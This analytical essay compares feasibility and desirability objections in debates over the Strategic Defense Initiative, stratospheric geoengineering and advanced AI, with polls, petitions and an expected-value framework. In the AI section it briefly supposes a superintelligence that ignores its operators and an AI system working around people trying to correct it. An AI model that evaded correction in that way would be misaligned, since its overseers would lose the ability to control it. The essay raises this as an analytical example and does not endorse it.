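# Separating "it will not work" from "it would be bad if it worked" in arguments about advanced AI

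## The two objections and the projects they were raised against

In late 1985 Clark Thompson, an assistant professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, circulated a petition among colleagues. It opposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), better known as Star Wars, a US research programme on shooting down nuclear missiles in flight. In their *Statement on Star Wars*, Thompson, Lawler and colleagues (1985) called the programme "technically dubious and politically unwise" and pledged to take no money from it. Eight people signed the Berkeley text. Similar petitions were circulating on other campuses, and by October 1986 the organisers of a merged version counted nearly 7,000 signatures from faculty and graduate students.

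The phrase joins two claims that need different evidence. "Technically dubious" concerns whether engineers could build a defence that works, which depends on lasers, sensors and software, and on what Soviet engineers could do to get past them. "Politically unwise" concerns how Soviet leaders would respond, what would become of arms treaties, and whether war would grow more likely. A successful laser test has little bearing on the political claim, and knowledge about Moscow can't show whether a laser can burn through a rocket. A person could accept either claim and reject the other without contradiction.

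People who oppose a large technical project often make both claims together. The first is a *feasibility objection*: the project will not achieve its stated aim, or not at an acceptable cost. The other is a *desirability objection*: the world would be worse if the project did achieve its aim. ("Politically unwise" is a little wider than this, since a programme can also do political damage by being tried and failing.)

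Suppose a town plans a bypass to take through traffic off its high street. One resident thinks new drivers will fill the road and the high street will stay as jammed as ever. This is a feasibility objection, and traffic counts from towns with bypasses would help to settle it. A shopkeeper thinks the bypass will work and that the shop will lose passing trade as a result. This is a desirability objection, and the relevant evidence would be shop takings in those other towns, not traffic counts. The money and years needed to build the road count towards the feasibility objection, because they are part of what it takes to reach the aim. The lost trade counts towards the desirability objection, because it would result from the bypass working.

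How worried the shopkeeper should be depends on how well the bypass works. If it diverts a tenth of the cars, the shops will barely be affected, but if it diverts nine tenths, some may close. So before the two neighbours argue about whether the bypass would be good for the town, they need a figure for how much traffic it would divert. Such a figure is a *capability level*, a statement of how much a system can do that is precise enough for people to judge its effects.

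At least one group of analysts approached SDI this way. *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985), by the Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised Congress on technical matters, described one controversy over whether a defence could reach the necessary capabilities at an acceptable cost, and another over whether various levels of defence would be desirable if they could be attained. The office's staff set out five levels, from no additional defence to one that would leave Soviet planners unable to be confident of destroying even one American city. For each level, they asked what would happen to nuclear strategy if both superpowers had it, setting aside for the moment whether anyone could build it.

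Their answers on feasibility also depended on the level of defence. A defence that made an attack on American missile silos less certain to succeed might be achievable with fairly well-understood technology. A defence that saved all or nearly all American cities from Soviet forces under no treaty limits did not appear feasible. The objection "it will not work" was therefore stronger against defending cities than against defending silos.

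### Missiles, retaliation and Reagan's speech

A ballistic missile is a rocket that burns its fuel in the first few minutes and then coasts. Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) have ranges above 5,500 kilometres. The American Physical Society's study *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) divides an ICBM's flight into three phases, each of which poses a different problem for a defender.

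| Phase | How long it lasts | What a defender faces |
|---|---|---|
| Boost | Three to five minutes | The engines give off a bright plume, but an interceptor has to start from close by to arrive in time |
| Midcourse | About 20 to 30 minutes on a path from North Korea to the continental United States | Warheads coast through space among discarded parts and any decoys |
| Terminal | Less than a minute | The warhead re-enters the atmosphere at about 100 kilometres, so interceptors must stand very near the target |

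The midcourse phase gives the defence the most time, but it is also when decoys are hardest to tell from warheads. Space has no air to slow a light balloon more than a heavy warhead, so the two travel together. Such a decoy is a *countermeasure*, a step an opponent takes to defeat a system. SDI's planners saw merit in a layered defence, which would attack missiles at several points in their flight.

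Until then the United States had relied on deterrence by retaliation. As Secretary of Defense, McNamara (1967) gave the standard account of it in the speech *Mutual Deterrence*. The country would keep enough nuclear weapons to inflict unacceptable damage on any attacker, even after absorbing a surprise attack, so that attacking would amount to suicide. He estimated that 400 one-megaton weapons delivered on the Soviet Union would destroy over a third of its population and half of its industry. He held that the United States must never allow another country to gain a *first-strike capability*, meaning the power to attack first and destroy the forces that would retaliate.

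This arrangement makes a shield controversial. Interceptors that can stop an attack can also stop a retaliation, especially if a first strike has already destroyed most of the other side's missiles. A government that builds a shield for protection may therefore look to its rival as if it is preparing to attack. Such suspicion already existed in the 1960s, when McNamara observed in a *Draft Memorandum* to President Johnson that the Soviets seemed to regard American forces as a potential first-strike threat, just as Americans regarded Soviet forces.

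The two governments dealt with the problem in the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), known as the ABM Treaty, by agreeing not to defend their national territory against ballistic missiles. Each could keep two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each. The treaty also banned developing, testing or deploying defences based at sea, in the air or in space, which ruled out much of what SDI's planners later wanted to build. A 1974 protocol cut the two sites to one. The Soviet Union kept its defence of Moscow. The United States chose a missile field near Grand Forks, North Dakota, and according to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, that site went inactive in 1976. The treaty lapsed on 13 June 2002, six months after the United States gave notice of withdrawal.

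The treaty's preamble gives a reason based on desirability, that limits on defences would help to curb the race in offensive weapons and lower the risk of nuclear war. Thirteen years later, the U.S. Department of State's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985) gave a different reason, that American officials had believed at the time that neither side could develop the technology for an effective defence. The department now thought that the science had advanced and the question deserved another look. If that was right, anyone who had supported the treaty only because defences could not work had reason to reconsider, but a supporter who feared what working defences would do had, if anything, more cause for worry.

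President Ronald Reagan had reopened the matter in a televised speech on 23 March 1983, the *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative* (Reagan, 1983). He asked, "Wouldn't it be better to save lives than to avenge them?" and called on scientists to find the means of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". He conceded that the work would probably take decades and that people could see defences, when paired with offensive weapons, as "fostering an aggressive policy". The speech that launched the programme therefore contained mild forms of both objections.

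The speech left some doubt about the aim, which made it harder to tell what a feasibility objection had to show. Some listeners took Reagan to be promising a nearly perfect shield over the American population, but the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that SDI was not pursuing a defence that could protect the population against a determined Soviet effort to overcome it. Officials described a longer process. They would find defences that cost less than the missiles needed to penetrate them, decide in the early or middle 1990s whether to develop them, and negotiate deep cuts in offensive weapons along the way. Showing that no shield could stop an all-out Soviet attack was therefore a good reply to the popular reading of the speech, but it did not address the official plan.

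Pollsters asked about the two matters separately. White House talking points from July 1986 reprint two surveys from January 1985. CBS News and *The New York Times* found that 62 per cent of respondents thought a missile shield could work and 23 per cent thought it could not. Gallup asked whether developing it would make the world safer from nuclear destruction; 50 per cent answered safer and 32 per cent less safe. The surveys questioned different people, so we cannot tell from them how many Americans held both objections at once. The White House was also choosing polls that suited it. Still, a larger share thought the shield would make the world less safe than thought it could not work, which suggests that a fair number of people expected it to work and disliked the prospect.

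### Cooling the planet with particles

*Stratospheric aerosol injection* means spreading reflective particles high in the atmosphere to cool the planet. It is the most discussed form of geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. In the usual proposal, aircraft would release sulphur dioxide about 20 kilometres up. The gas turns into tiny droplets that scatter a small share of incoming sunlight back into space. Large volcanic eruptions have the same effect. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991, the world cooled by roughly half a degree Celsius for a year or so.

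The droplets fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, so the aircraft would have to keep flying for as long as people wanted the cooling. The method would not remove carbon dioxide, which would keep making the oceans more acidic. Nobody has yet tried the method on a scale that would change the climate. A capability level is easy to state here, at least for average temperature, as some number of tenths of a degree of cooling kept up for some number of years.

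### What the AI laboratories are trying to build

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already sell AI models that write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision, and they intend to build more capable ones. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman published on 30 November 2026, calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and looks ahead to *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

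The same statement calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to the summary in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the laboratories would agree on those limits and would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. This is an argument about capability levels from people who are building AI. Altman and Brockman want more capable AI than exists today but think that some further level would be too much.

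Their reason concerns *control*, people's ability to make an AI system do what they intend and to stop or correct it. Control makes objections harder to classify because it may or may not be part of the aim. Suppose someone warns that a superintelligence would outthink everyone and ignore its operators, with dreadful results. This is a desirability objection if the aim is simply superintelligence, since the project would have succeeded. It is a feasibility objection if the aim is superintelligence under human control, since the project would have failed. OpenAI's stated aim includes control, but critics often have in mind superintelligence alone, so the two sides can misunderstand each other even while agreeing about what would happen.

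The clearest recent evidence of how capable the models are comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge found it with Claude, Anthropic's model. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day. Also on 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Their solution was stronger than one OpenAI had released in September.

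Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026) noted that some people wondered whether the Riemann proof marked the beginning of superintelligence. The proof does put these systems at the frontier of a very hard field. But superintelligence is defined as being able to do nearly all intellectual work, and much of that work has no equivalent of a proof-checker. A correct proof also isn't evidence either way about whether such systems can be controlled.

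### Why compare them

Arguments about advanced AI are mostly about things that have not happened yet, so it is hard to know which to trust. SDI and geoengineering are useful comparisons because people have argued about them in print for decades. We can check a 1985 forecast about missile defence against the forty years that followed. Geoengineering provides a weaker check because nobody has deployed it, but we can compare the early objections with later findings.

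Even the SDI record is a better test of the objection that a defence would not work than of the objection that it would be bad if it worked. Later events can show that a defence was not built or that it performed badly, but no country has ever had a nearly perfect defence, so they show much less about whether one would have been a disaster.

The projects also differ in ways that limit how far lessons from one apply to another. A missile shield has an opponent who can adapt to it. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that Soviet engineers would have about as long to develop countermeasures as American engineers had to develop the defence, so a good test result might mean little ten years later. Sunlight and sulphur do not adapt in this way, whatever rival governments may do. Most AI products do not face a rival state trying to make them fail either, although thieves and pranksters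 do try to get round their safeguards. Control may be an exception, because if an AI system works around the people trying to correct it, its developers have a problem rather like the missile engineer's.

Unlike missile defence, AI has commercial users. A language model that makes mistakes is still worth paying for, and its sales help fund a better one. Millions of customers find out every day what it can and cannot do, and a claim that AI will never manage some task can be out of date within months. The only full test of a defence against nuclear ICBMs is a nuclear attack. According to the American Physical Society, such a defence "provides decisive protection only once it is nearly perfect", because a single warhead that gets through can destroy a city, yet rivals start to react as soon as construction begins.

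## What the critics of Star Wars wrote

The Pledge of Non-Participation was the merged petition that academic scientists signed against SDI. Faculty at Cornell University and the University of Illinois wrote it together, and it shares most of its argument with the Berkeley text. Thomsen's teaching case *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (2018) reprints the pledge in full.

By mid-May 1986 about 6,500 people had signed the Pledge, 3,700 faculty and 2,800 graduate students. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*, the organisers had signed up 57 per cent of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments. By the time the total reached nearly 7,000, the share was nearly 60 per cent. James Ionson, an SDI official, replied that most signers worked in fields the programme did not need. We can't tell from a signature which of the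 Pledge's claims the signer found convincing, because nobody could sign only part of it.

### The Pledge, claim by claim

The drafters opened by calling SDI "ill-conceived and dangerous", which roughly matches the two objections. Some of the claims that followed fit neither. They concern either *harm from a failed attempt*, such as wasted money, provoked rivals or misplaced trust, or side effects that would occur whether or not the defence worked.

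| What the signers claimed | What kind of claim it is |
|---|---|
| A defence reliable enough to protect the American population from a Soviet attack is "not technically feasible" | Feasibility objection |
| A more limited system would only speed up the arms race, in offensive missiles and in defences | Desirability objection if a limited system is the aim; harm from a failed attempt if the aim is to protect the population |
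| The programme would endanger arms control agreements and make negotiation harder | Harm from trying, whether or not the defence works |
| The programme is a step towards weapons and a strategy "likely to trigger a nuclear holocaust" | Desirability objection, with no capability level given |
| SDI money is likelier than other funding to restrict academic freedom and blur the line between open and secret research | Harm from the research itself, whether or not the defence works |
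| Taking the money would lend a university's name to a programme of "dubious scientific validity" and help it in Congress | A reason to boycott, which depends on the other claims |

Only the claim about protecting the population is a pure feasibility objection, and the Pledge's drafters gave no argument for it. Thompson and colleagues had written that such a defence was not feasible "in the foreseeable future", but the drafters left out that qualification.

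The claim about a limited system is harder to classify because it depends on what SDI was for. Such a system would be a failure if the aim was to protect everyone, but a success if the aim was only to make a Soviet attack less certain to succeed. Signers could consistently make both this claim and the feasibility objection, since the two concern different levels of capability. But the word "only" in the claim is too strong. As SDI's supporters pointed out, a limited defence might stop a single missile launched by accident, so the drafters needed to argue that the harm would outweigh this benefit.

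A signer could accept both claims and still welcome a perfect shield. The drafters came closest to opposing such a shield when they wrote of a nuclear holocaust, but they did not explain how well the weapons would have to work to cause one.

The critics gave much more support for their claim about academic freedom. SDI officials had openly conceded that a successful unclassified project might become classified. University groups doing open work would probably belong to consortia with groups doing secret work, and export law might restrict what they could share. A physicist who badly wanted a missile shield could still have refused SDI money for these reasons.

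### How other critics argued

Scientists at industrial and government laboratories instead wrote an open letter to Congress, dated June 1986, asking it to hold SDI to "a scale appropriate to exploratory research" (Anderson, Backus and colleagues, 1986). The letter's 14 sponsors included five Nobel laureates and John Backus, who invented the programming language FORTRAN. They did not ask anyone to refuse funds. According to *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*, a June 1986 report in Physics Today, laboratory staff had little say over where their money came from, so a pledge to refuse it might have amounted to a promise to resign.

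The sponsors distinguished between the capability levels more carefully than the Pledge's drafters had. They thought that making nuclear weapons obsolete was not feasible in the foreseeable future. They wrote that partial defences would escalate the arms race and put treaties at risk without fundamentally changing the policy of deterrence. They also asked whether the country could spare the scientists and engineers. They said they were objecting before the research was finished because a programme of this size might soon have too much momentum to stop.

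The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, ran a full-page advertisement in *The New York Times* on 30 May 1985. Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists* lists its four charges: Star Wars was technologically naive, militarily foolhardy, economically ruinous and morally repugnant. The group's technical claim, that there was "not a shred of scientific evidence that it will work", is weaker than saying that it cannot work. Its military claim was that the plan's mere existence escalated the arms race. If so, the plan had already done some harm that no later test result could undo.

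John Kogut, an Illinois physicist who spoke for the boycott, put the danger first in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*. His "overriding reason" was that SDI would make nuclear war more likely while offering "only imaginary protection from its consequences". He also wrote that nuclear war would inexorably follow if both superpowers had space weapons. This is a very strong prediction about governments, which a physicist has no special means of making. Kogut's title comes from the Nobel laureate Sheldon Glashow, who had called SDI "dumb, destabilizing and damned dangerous".

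Wolfgang Panofsky of the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center took a milder position. In 1983, Time's *Reagan for the Defense* quoted him as calling it "infeasible" to design a defence that would intercept everything. In *The Strategic Defense Initiative: Perception vs Reality*, Panofsky (1985) supported further research within treaty limits but objected to the existing programme. He thought it was too large and too political, raised false hopes, and endangered national and world security.

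Some critics based their whole case on harms from a failed attempt, such as false hopes. The Congressional Research Service's *Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI)* (1988) summarised their argument that a perfect shield was impossible, and that pursuing one on false expectations would speed up the arms race and weaken the reasons not to use nuclear weapons first. On this view, SDI was dangerous because it would fail, so anyone who holds it should become less worried as the technology improves.

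A survey gave physicists a chance to answer the questions separately. The Union of Concerned Scientists paid a polling firm to telephone 549 members of the American Physical Society, chosen at random. Physics Today reported the results:

- Two thirds thought it improbable that SDI could defend the whole population, but more thought an effective defence of missile silos likely than thought it unlikely.
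- By 83 per cent to 11, they agreed that the Russians could develop countermeasures to a system that worked against current weapons.
- By 54 per cent to 29, they considered SDI a step in the wrong direction.
- They opposed deployment by 62 per cent to 23 but favoured basic laboratory research by 77 per cent to 21.

The survey's sponsor opposed SDI, but the respondents were chosen at random, so it is better evidence of what physicists thought than any petition. On the whole, their views were close to Panofsky's. Many expected a defence of missile silos to work but still did not want the government to deploy SDI.

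### The supporters' case

In November 1985 a group of scientists and non-scientists at a seminar in Washington signed a statement in favour of strategic defence. In the excerpts that Thomsen reprints, they supported research "to establish the feasibility" of a defence and wrote that a defence could make nuclear attack less likely "if sufficiently effective". They called defence "morally preferable to the current strategy of naked offensive confrontation". They also argued that the existing standoff was becoming more dangerous because missiles were growing accurate enough to destroy the forces meant for retaliation, more countries were acquiring nuclear weapons, and someone might launch a missile by accident.

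These supporters argued more carefully than the Pledge's drafters in one respect, because they treated feasibility as unknown and made their view of the benefits conditional on it. But in the excerpts they do not say what would count as sufficiently effective, or discuss the years when a defence would be only partly built. The Pledge's warning about limited systems applies to those years.

Other supporters also combined the two questions, as the critics had. The Science and Engineering Committee for a Secure World, a group of around 90 scientists, told a Senate subcommittee in May 1986 that it was "unscientific and unwise" to oppose SDI hastily. The phrase resembles Berkeley's "technically dubious and politically unwise", but it criticises opposition to SDI. In *A Disquieting Refusal* (1985), student editors at The Harvard Crimson found it ironic that physicists should call the plan unfeasible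 when their profession had put a man on the Moon. The Moon landing shows that engineers can do astonishing things, but it is weaker evidence for missile defence, because no opponent was trying to shoot down the rocket or use decoys to hide its target.

### How the official aim changed

In a March 1983 speech, Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". In January 1984 he signed the secret directive that set up the programme, The White House's *Strategic Defense Initiative* (1984). It gave the programme a smaller task, to "demonstrate the technical feasibility of enhancing deterrence" through greater reliance on defences. The phrase soon became public, and Anna (1985), in *Managing the Transition from Nuclear Offense to Strategic Defense*, complained that the directive had "diluted" the president's goal. Anna supported the programme and was writing for the Heritage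 Foundation, a conservative think tank. Anna also called feasibility "a rather elusive objective", because people disagreed about what the word meant in this context.

In May 1985 Reagan issued another secret directive, The White House's *Presenting the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985), on how officials should describe the programme. He still named the elimination of nuclear weapons as the ultimate goal, and he ruled out a programme that merely protected American missiles. But he also called successful defences "an enhancement of deterrence" and warned officials not to question the morality of threatening retaliation, since the country would depend on that threat for many years. This fits poorly with his own question in 1983 about saving lives rather than avenging them.

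The May directive also contains a direct answer to two desirability objections. Officials were to judge a defence desirable only if it met two conditions:

- It had to be *survivable*, meaning that an enemy could not easily destroy the defence itself. Otherwise the enemy might be tempted to strike at it first in a crisis.
- It had to be *cost-effective at the margin*, meaning that extra defence would cost less than the extra missiles needed to defeat it. Otherwise the Soviets would have reason to build more missiles.

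Reagan turned fears about Soviet behaviour into requirements that engineers could try to meet. If he was right about what drives an arms race, critics could show that a defence was undesirable by showing that it could not meet these requirements. He may have been too optimistic, because a government that feels threatened may build missiles even when they are poor value for money.

By 1988 the aim had narrowed further. The Congressional Research Service reported that a first phase of defence would be designed to destroy a certain portion of Soviet warheads, enough to deny Soviet planners confidence in a first strike. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had based this requirement largely on the technology available and the Soviet threat they expected. It is hard to show that engineers will miss a target chosen this way, and harder still when the portion is secret, as it was here. Critics could still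 argue that Soviet countermeasures would soon push the system below its target, and the Research Service raised that possibility itself.

Many critics kept arguing against the goal set out in the president's speech. In June 1986, more than two years after the first directive, Anderson and colleagues still quoted making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete" as the stated goal. Simon Worden, an assistant to SDI's director, told Physics Today that officials were upset by the persistent "misconception" that they wanted a perfect defence. He had a point about the working plan, but the president still held the larger goal as his ultimate aim, and the pro-SDI committee that testified in May 1986 was still promising to "protect our people from a nuclear attack".

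Once the plan changed to stopping only some warheads, the critics' case depended mostly on the Pledge's claim that a limited system would speed up the arms race. This is largely a claim about what Soviet leaders would do, and physicists had much less authority on that than on technical questions.

### What the American Physical Society found in 1987

The most detailed public study of feasibility covered only part of the programme. The American Physical Society asked a panel to examine directed energy weapons (lasers and particle beams) because people expected them to play a crucial role in SDI. The panel worked for 18 months, had access to classified information and included scientists from weapons laboratories. The security review then took half a year, and at one stage SDI officials considered roughly half the draft classified, according to Physics Today's *APS releases report on directed-energy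 weapons*.

*Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons*, by Bloembergen, Patel, Avizonis and colleagues, came out on 23 April 1987. It estimated that every candidate weapon needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality, and some far more, before anyone could seriously consider it for missile defence.

| Type of laser | What engineers had demonstrated | Further increase needed |
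|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen or deuterium fluoride | More than 200 kilowatts | At least 100-fold in power |
| Atomic iodine | 5 kilowatts | At least 100,000-fold in power |
| Excimer (ultraviolet) | About 10 kilojoules in a single pulse | At least 10,000-fold in pulse energy |

Overall, the panel concluded that there was not enough information to decide whether the weapons could reach the required levels, and that finding out would take "a decade or more of intensive research" even in the best of circumstances. Critics had wanted a stronger conclusion. Jay Orear, a Cornell physicist, had proposed that the society declare that "no amount of effort and cost" could make nuclear weapons obsolete by defending the population, at least while the Soviet Union stayed in the arms race. The panel's finding does not support a claim that strong. One member, Petras Avizonis of the Air Force Weapons Laboratory,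 told a newspaper that "there was no basic science that said you cannot do it". The article appears in the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization's *Perspectives On The American Physical Society Directed Energy Report* (1987), in which SDI officials also called the panel's conclusions "subjective and unduly pessimistic" and listed recent advances that the panel had missed.

The Heritage Foundation attacked the study the day after its release. Holmes (1987), in *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed*, called it "basically good physics" as far as it went but complained that the panel had ignored kinetic weapons, which destroy a target by hitting it. These were the most promising defences for the 1990s, and Holmes was right that they mattered, because SDI's planned first phase relied on them entirely. The panel had stated that it was not reviewing them, so the omission was not an error,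 but it meant that the study could not show that SDI as a whole would fail.

A month later, *Scientists Uncover Serious Errors in Controversial Study on SDI* (Holmes, 1987) reported harsher criticism from Lowell Wood and Gregory Canavan, physicists at the Livermore and Los Alamos weapons laboratories. They claimed that the panel had made errors of up to a factor of 100, all of which made defence look harder. They thought six million watts would be enough for excimer lasers, where the panel had said one billion, and that chemical lasers fell short by about tenfold rather than a hundredfold. These differences matter a great deal for forecasting how long the work would take, but even on Wood and Canavan's figures the chemical lasers were not yet powerful enough.

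The panel had left arms control, strategic stability and cost out of its conclusions, but the society's governing Council addressed them. On 24 April it issued a statement that summarised the panel's findings and, on the same page, urged "no early commitment to the deployment of SDI components". Fourteen members of the study group objected in an open letter, *The APS Council and the DEW study* (Avizonis, Bloembergen and colleagues, 1987), to being included in statements "on matters neither we nor they studied". Val Fitch, the society's president, replied that the press had barely noticed the Council's statement, but conceded that it might have been better not to restate the panel's conclusions in it.

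### Why the technical claims came first

Those fourteen scientists were protecting the technical authority that made their work useful in politics. Readers on both sides might accept a physicist's figure for laser power, but they had no such reason to accept a physicist's opinion of Soviet leaders. In *Disciplining Technopolitics*, Rebecca Slayton argues that experts in the SDI debate relied on "disciplined projections", predictions based on the accepted mathematical rules of their field, to speak with certainty about a system that did not yet exist.

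Physicists analysed idealised systems. They could calculate how much energy a beam must deliver to a missile of a given hardness at a given distance, without knowing who would build the laser or how well. Computer experts dealt with complex systems that go wrong, as most readers have seen when a program crashes, and according to Slayton they persuaded people by appealing to common sense. Slayton's *Speaking as scientists* finds that physicists reached some consensus by appealing to natural laws, while computer professionals remained divided between theory and practice. David Parnas and John McCarthy, for instance, disagreed about whether anyone could write dependable software for SDI.

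Slayton's account helps to explain why the Pledge and the Union of Concerned Scientists' advertisement both began with technical feasibility. Scientists had a special right to speak on that question, and their opponents knew it. Secretary of State George Shultz criticised eminent scientists for speaking out on behalf of political ideas. Arno Penzias, a Nobel laureate at Bell Labs, refused to sign the Union of Concerned Scientists' position paper, calling it "more polemic than science". He told Physics Today that it would be dishonest to use his credentials to take a position on research he had not studied. Ionson also challenged the scientists' authority when he replied to the Pledge that most of its signers were in the wrong fields.

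The boycott mixed science with politics. Slayton's *Discursive Choices* treats it as a social movement whose members challenged how the military funded universities while presenting themselves in ways that fitted existing institutions. Refusing the money was a political act, but they did so "as working scientists", in the words of the Pledge.

The order of claims on a petition is therefore a poor guide to why people signed it. Kogut wrote that the overriding reason was the risk of war. Some supporters of SDI concluded that the technical objections were a cover. Daniel Graham, a retired general who promoted the program, wrote in a letter to the *Los Angeles Times*, *'Star Wars' and Missile Defense*, that Panofsky's opposition came from "his political views" and that nobody should take him seriously until he admitted it. Graham may have been right about the motive, but that had no bearing on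 whether the lasers could be made powerful enough.

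## How the two objections fit together logically

If a missile shield is going to fail, the danger from a working one will never arrive. So someone who thought that SDI would fail, and also that a working shield would make nuclear war more likely, did not necessarily have two reasons to worry about it. Simple arithmetic helps show when the two objections add up and when one weakens the other.

Set the value of not trying at zero. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, *W* the value of success and *F* the value of a failed attempt. The attempt is then worth

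*pW* + (1 − *p*)*F*

which is the average of the two outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. The feasibility objection is that *p* is low. The desirability objection is that *W* is negative. Harm from a failed attempt means that *F* is negative. People often overlook this third objection, perhaps because it sounds so much like "it will not work".

Treating *W* as a single number is a simplification, since the value of success usually varies with the capability level. The zero stands for whatever would happen without the project. SDI's supporters thought that the existing standoff was becoming more dangerous. If they were right, the fair comparison was with that worsening future, and a successful shield was worth more than a comparison with the existing standoff would suggest.

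### A worked example

Suppose a failed attempt would waste some money and annoy some rivals, so *F* is −5. The first two rows of the table differ only in whether success would be very good or very bad. In the third row, success would be bad and failure would be much worse.

| Value of success (*W*) | Value of a failed attempt (*F*) | Value of trying if *p* = 0.1 | Value of trying if *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
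| +100 | −5 | 5.5 | 47.5 |
| −100 | −5 | −14.5 | −52.5 |
| −20 | −100 | −92 | −60 |

Long odds are bad news for a supporter who accepts the first row but good news for a critic who accepts the second, because under the second row, raising the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.5 more than triples the attempt's expected harm. A critic who expects catastrophe from success and a modest loss from failure should hope the attempt fails, since "it will not work" is a reassurance rather than a further objection when success is worse than failure.

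In the third row, however, "it will not work" is a further objection, because failure is worse than success. Suppose a dam would flood a village's fields if it held, and the village itself if it burst. The villagers can oppose the dam and still want good engineers. Whether better odds of success are welcome therefore depends on whether *W* is higher or lower than *F*, not on the sign of *W*.

The feasibility objection is weaker on its own than it sounds. If success is worth +100 (*W*) and failure −5 (*F*), the attempt breaks even when the probability of success (*p*) is 5/105, or just under 5 per cent, so a critic has to show that the odds are worse than about one in twenty. If *F* were −50, the critic would only have to show that they are worse than one in three. If failure did no harm, any chance of success would justify trying. A critic who thinks that a good project will probably fail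 therefore has to say how bad the failure would be.

Some harms come whether the project works or not, and these lower *W* and *F* by the same amount. The Arms Control Association's *Evaluating the Criteria for NMD Deployment* (NMD is national missile defence) quotes a critic who described damage to arms control as "the real costs of an early decision to deploy". Russia was refusing to amend the ABM Treaty, regardless of how well the interceptors performed. Anyone who bases their case on harms like this does not need to take a position on whether the project will work.

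### The chance of success if someone really tries

Political philosophers have spent some years working out what "feasible" means, mainly to determine when "we can't" is a good excuse. Their answers help define *p*.

Brennan and Southwood (2007), in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, argue that something is feasible if it has a reasonable probability of success *conditional upon trying*, not if it is simply likely to happen. Their example is a father so lazy that he will almost certainly stay in bed instead of going to his daughter's hockey game. Going is feasible for him because nothing prevents it, and he is unlikely to get there only because he is unlikely to try.

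In *Political Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith start from the rough idea that a state of affairs is feasible if we could bring it about. They split this idea into two tests, which Hamlin (2017) sets out in full in *Feasibility Four Ways*. An outcome passes the first test if no *hard constraint*, such as a law of logic or nature, rules it out. The second test is a matter of degree, so one outcome is more feasible than another if it is more probable when someone tries to bring it about, given *soft constraints* such as the economy, existing institutions and culture.

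Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, writes this second kind of feasibility as P(*O* | max *A*), the probability of the outcome given the action most likely to produce it. For example, whether someone can break a window depends on the chance that it breaks if they throw a brick at it, not if they stare at it. Lawford-Smith also holds that feasibility is independent of desirability and of the risks of trying, and that people decide what to do by weighing all three, which are very close to *p*, *W* and *F*.

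On this account, other people's behaviour is one of the soft constraints, but one's own reluctance is not. Soviet decoys therefore belong in *p*. A prediction that Congress would lose interest and cut the budget was a feasibility objection for the officials running SDI, because Congress was an outside obstacle to them. For the United States as a whole, it was only a prediction that the country would stop trying.

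The conditional definition has a known difficulty. In *The feasibility issue*, Southwood describes a champion swimmer who is so afraid of jellyfish, to the point of phobia, that he cannot bring himself to attempt a rescue. He would succeed if he tried, so the rescue is feasible under the definition, which strikes many people as wrong. The problem matters less for projects like SDI, whose backers were eager to begin.

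Southwood also argues that "too costly" and "infeasible" are different complaints. A very costly plan may still deserve consideration if every alternative is worse, whereas an infeasible one does not. The two are harder to separate in arguments over large projects. A defence that costs more than the missiles needed to overwhelm it will eventually lose to them, so its cost affects whether it works. A critic can allow for cost by counting only an affordable system as a success, or by subtracting the money from both *W* and *F*, but doing both counts the cost twice.

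People also slip from one proposal to another. They judge that a carbon-neutral economy is infeasible, in Southwood's example, when what they have grounds to reject is a carbon-neutral economy without higher petrol prices. The equivalent slip over missile defence is to go from "no shield can protect every city" to "missile defence cannot work". (Southwood adds that people sometimes call a thing infeasible because they think it wrong.)

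Feasibility objections also depend on the period they cover. Hamlin distinguishes what is feasible given the resources and true laws of nature from what is feasible given present knowledge. Space flight was always feasible in the first sense, but not in the second until well into the twentieth century. The Berkeley petition makes the second kind of claim because it includes the words "in the foreseeable future". The Pledge omits those words and so makes a much stronger claim. A desirability objection does not go out of date just because engineers learn more, although other events may overtake it.

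In *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness*, Southwood argues that we use the word "feasible" to mark which actions are worth deliberating about. If we could not abolish all poverty, it would be odd to decide to do it, and just as odd to decide against it. A completely successful feasibility objection would therefore end the discussion, and nobody would need to ask whether a working shield was a good idea. But the objection succeeds completely only if *p* is practically zero, and the physicists who studied laser weapons for SDI in 1987 could not say that it was. Carey (2025), in *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility*, replies that we also use judgements of feasibility to choose among options already under consideration, where a less feasible one may be worth pursuing because its result would be better. Carey's account seems to better describe most disputes over technology, where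 the odds are uncertain and the stakes large.

### Futility, perversity and jeopardy

The economist Albert Hirschman sorted objections to reform in his book *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991). Hirschman (1988), in *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, had already set out the scheme in a lecture:

- *Futility*: the attempt will change nothing that matters.
- *Perversity*: the attempt will produce the opposite of what its supporters want.
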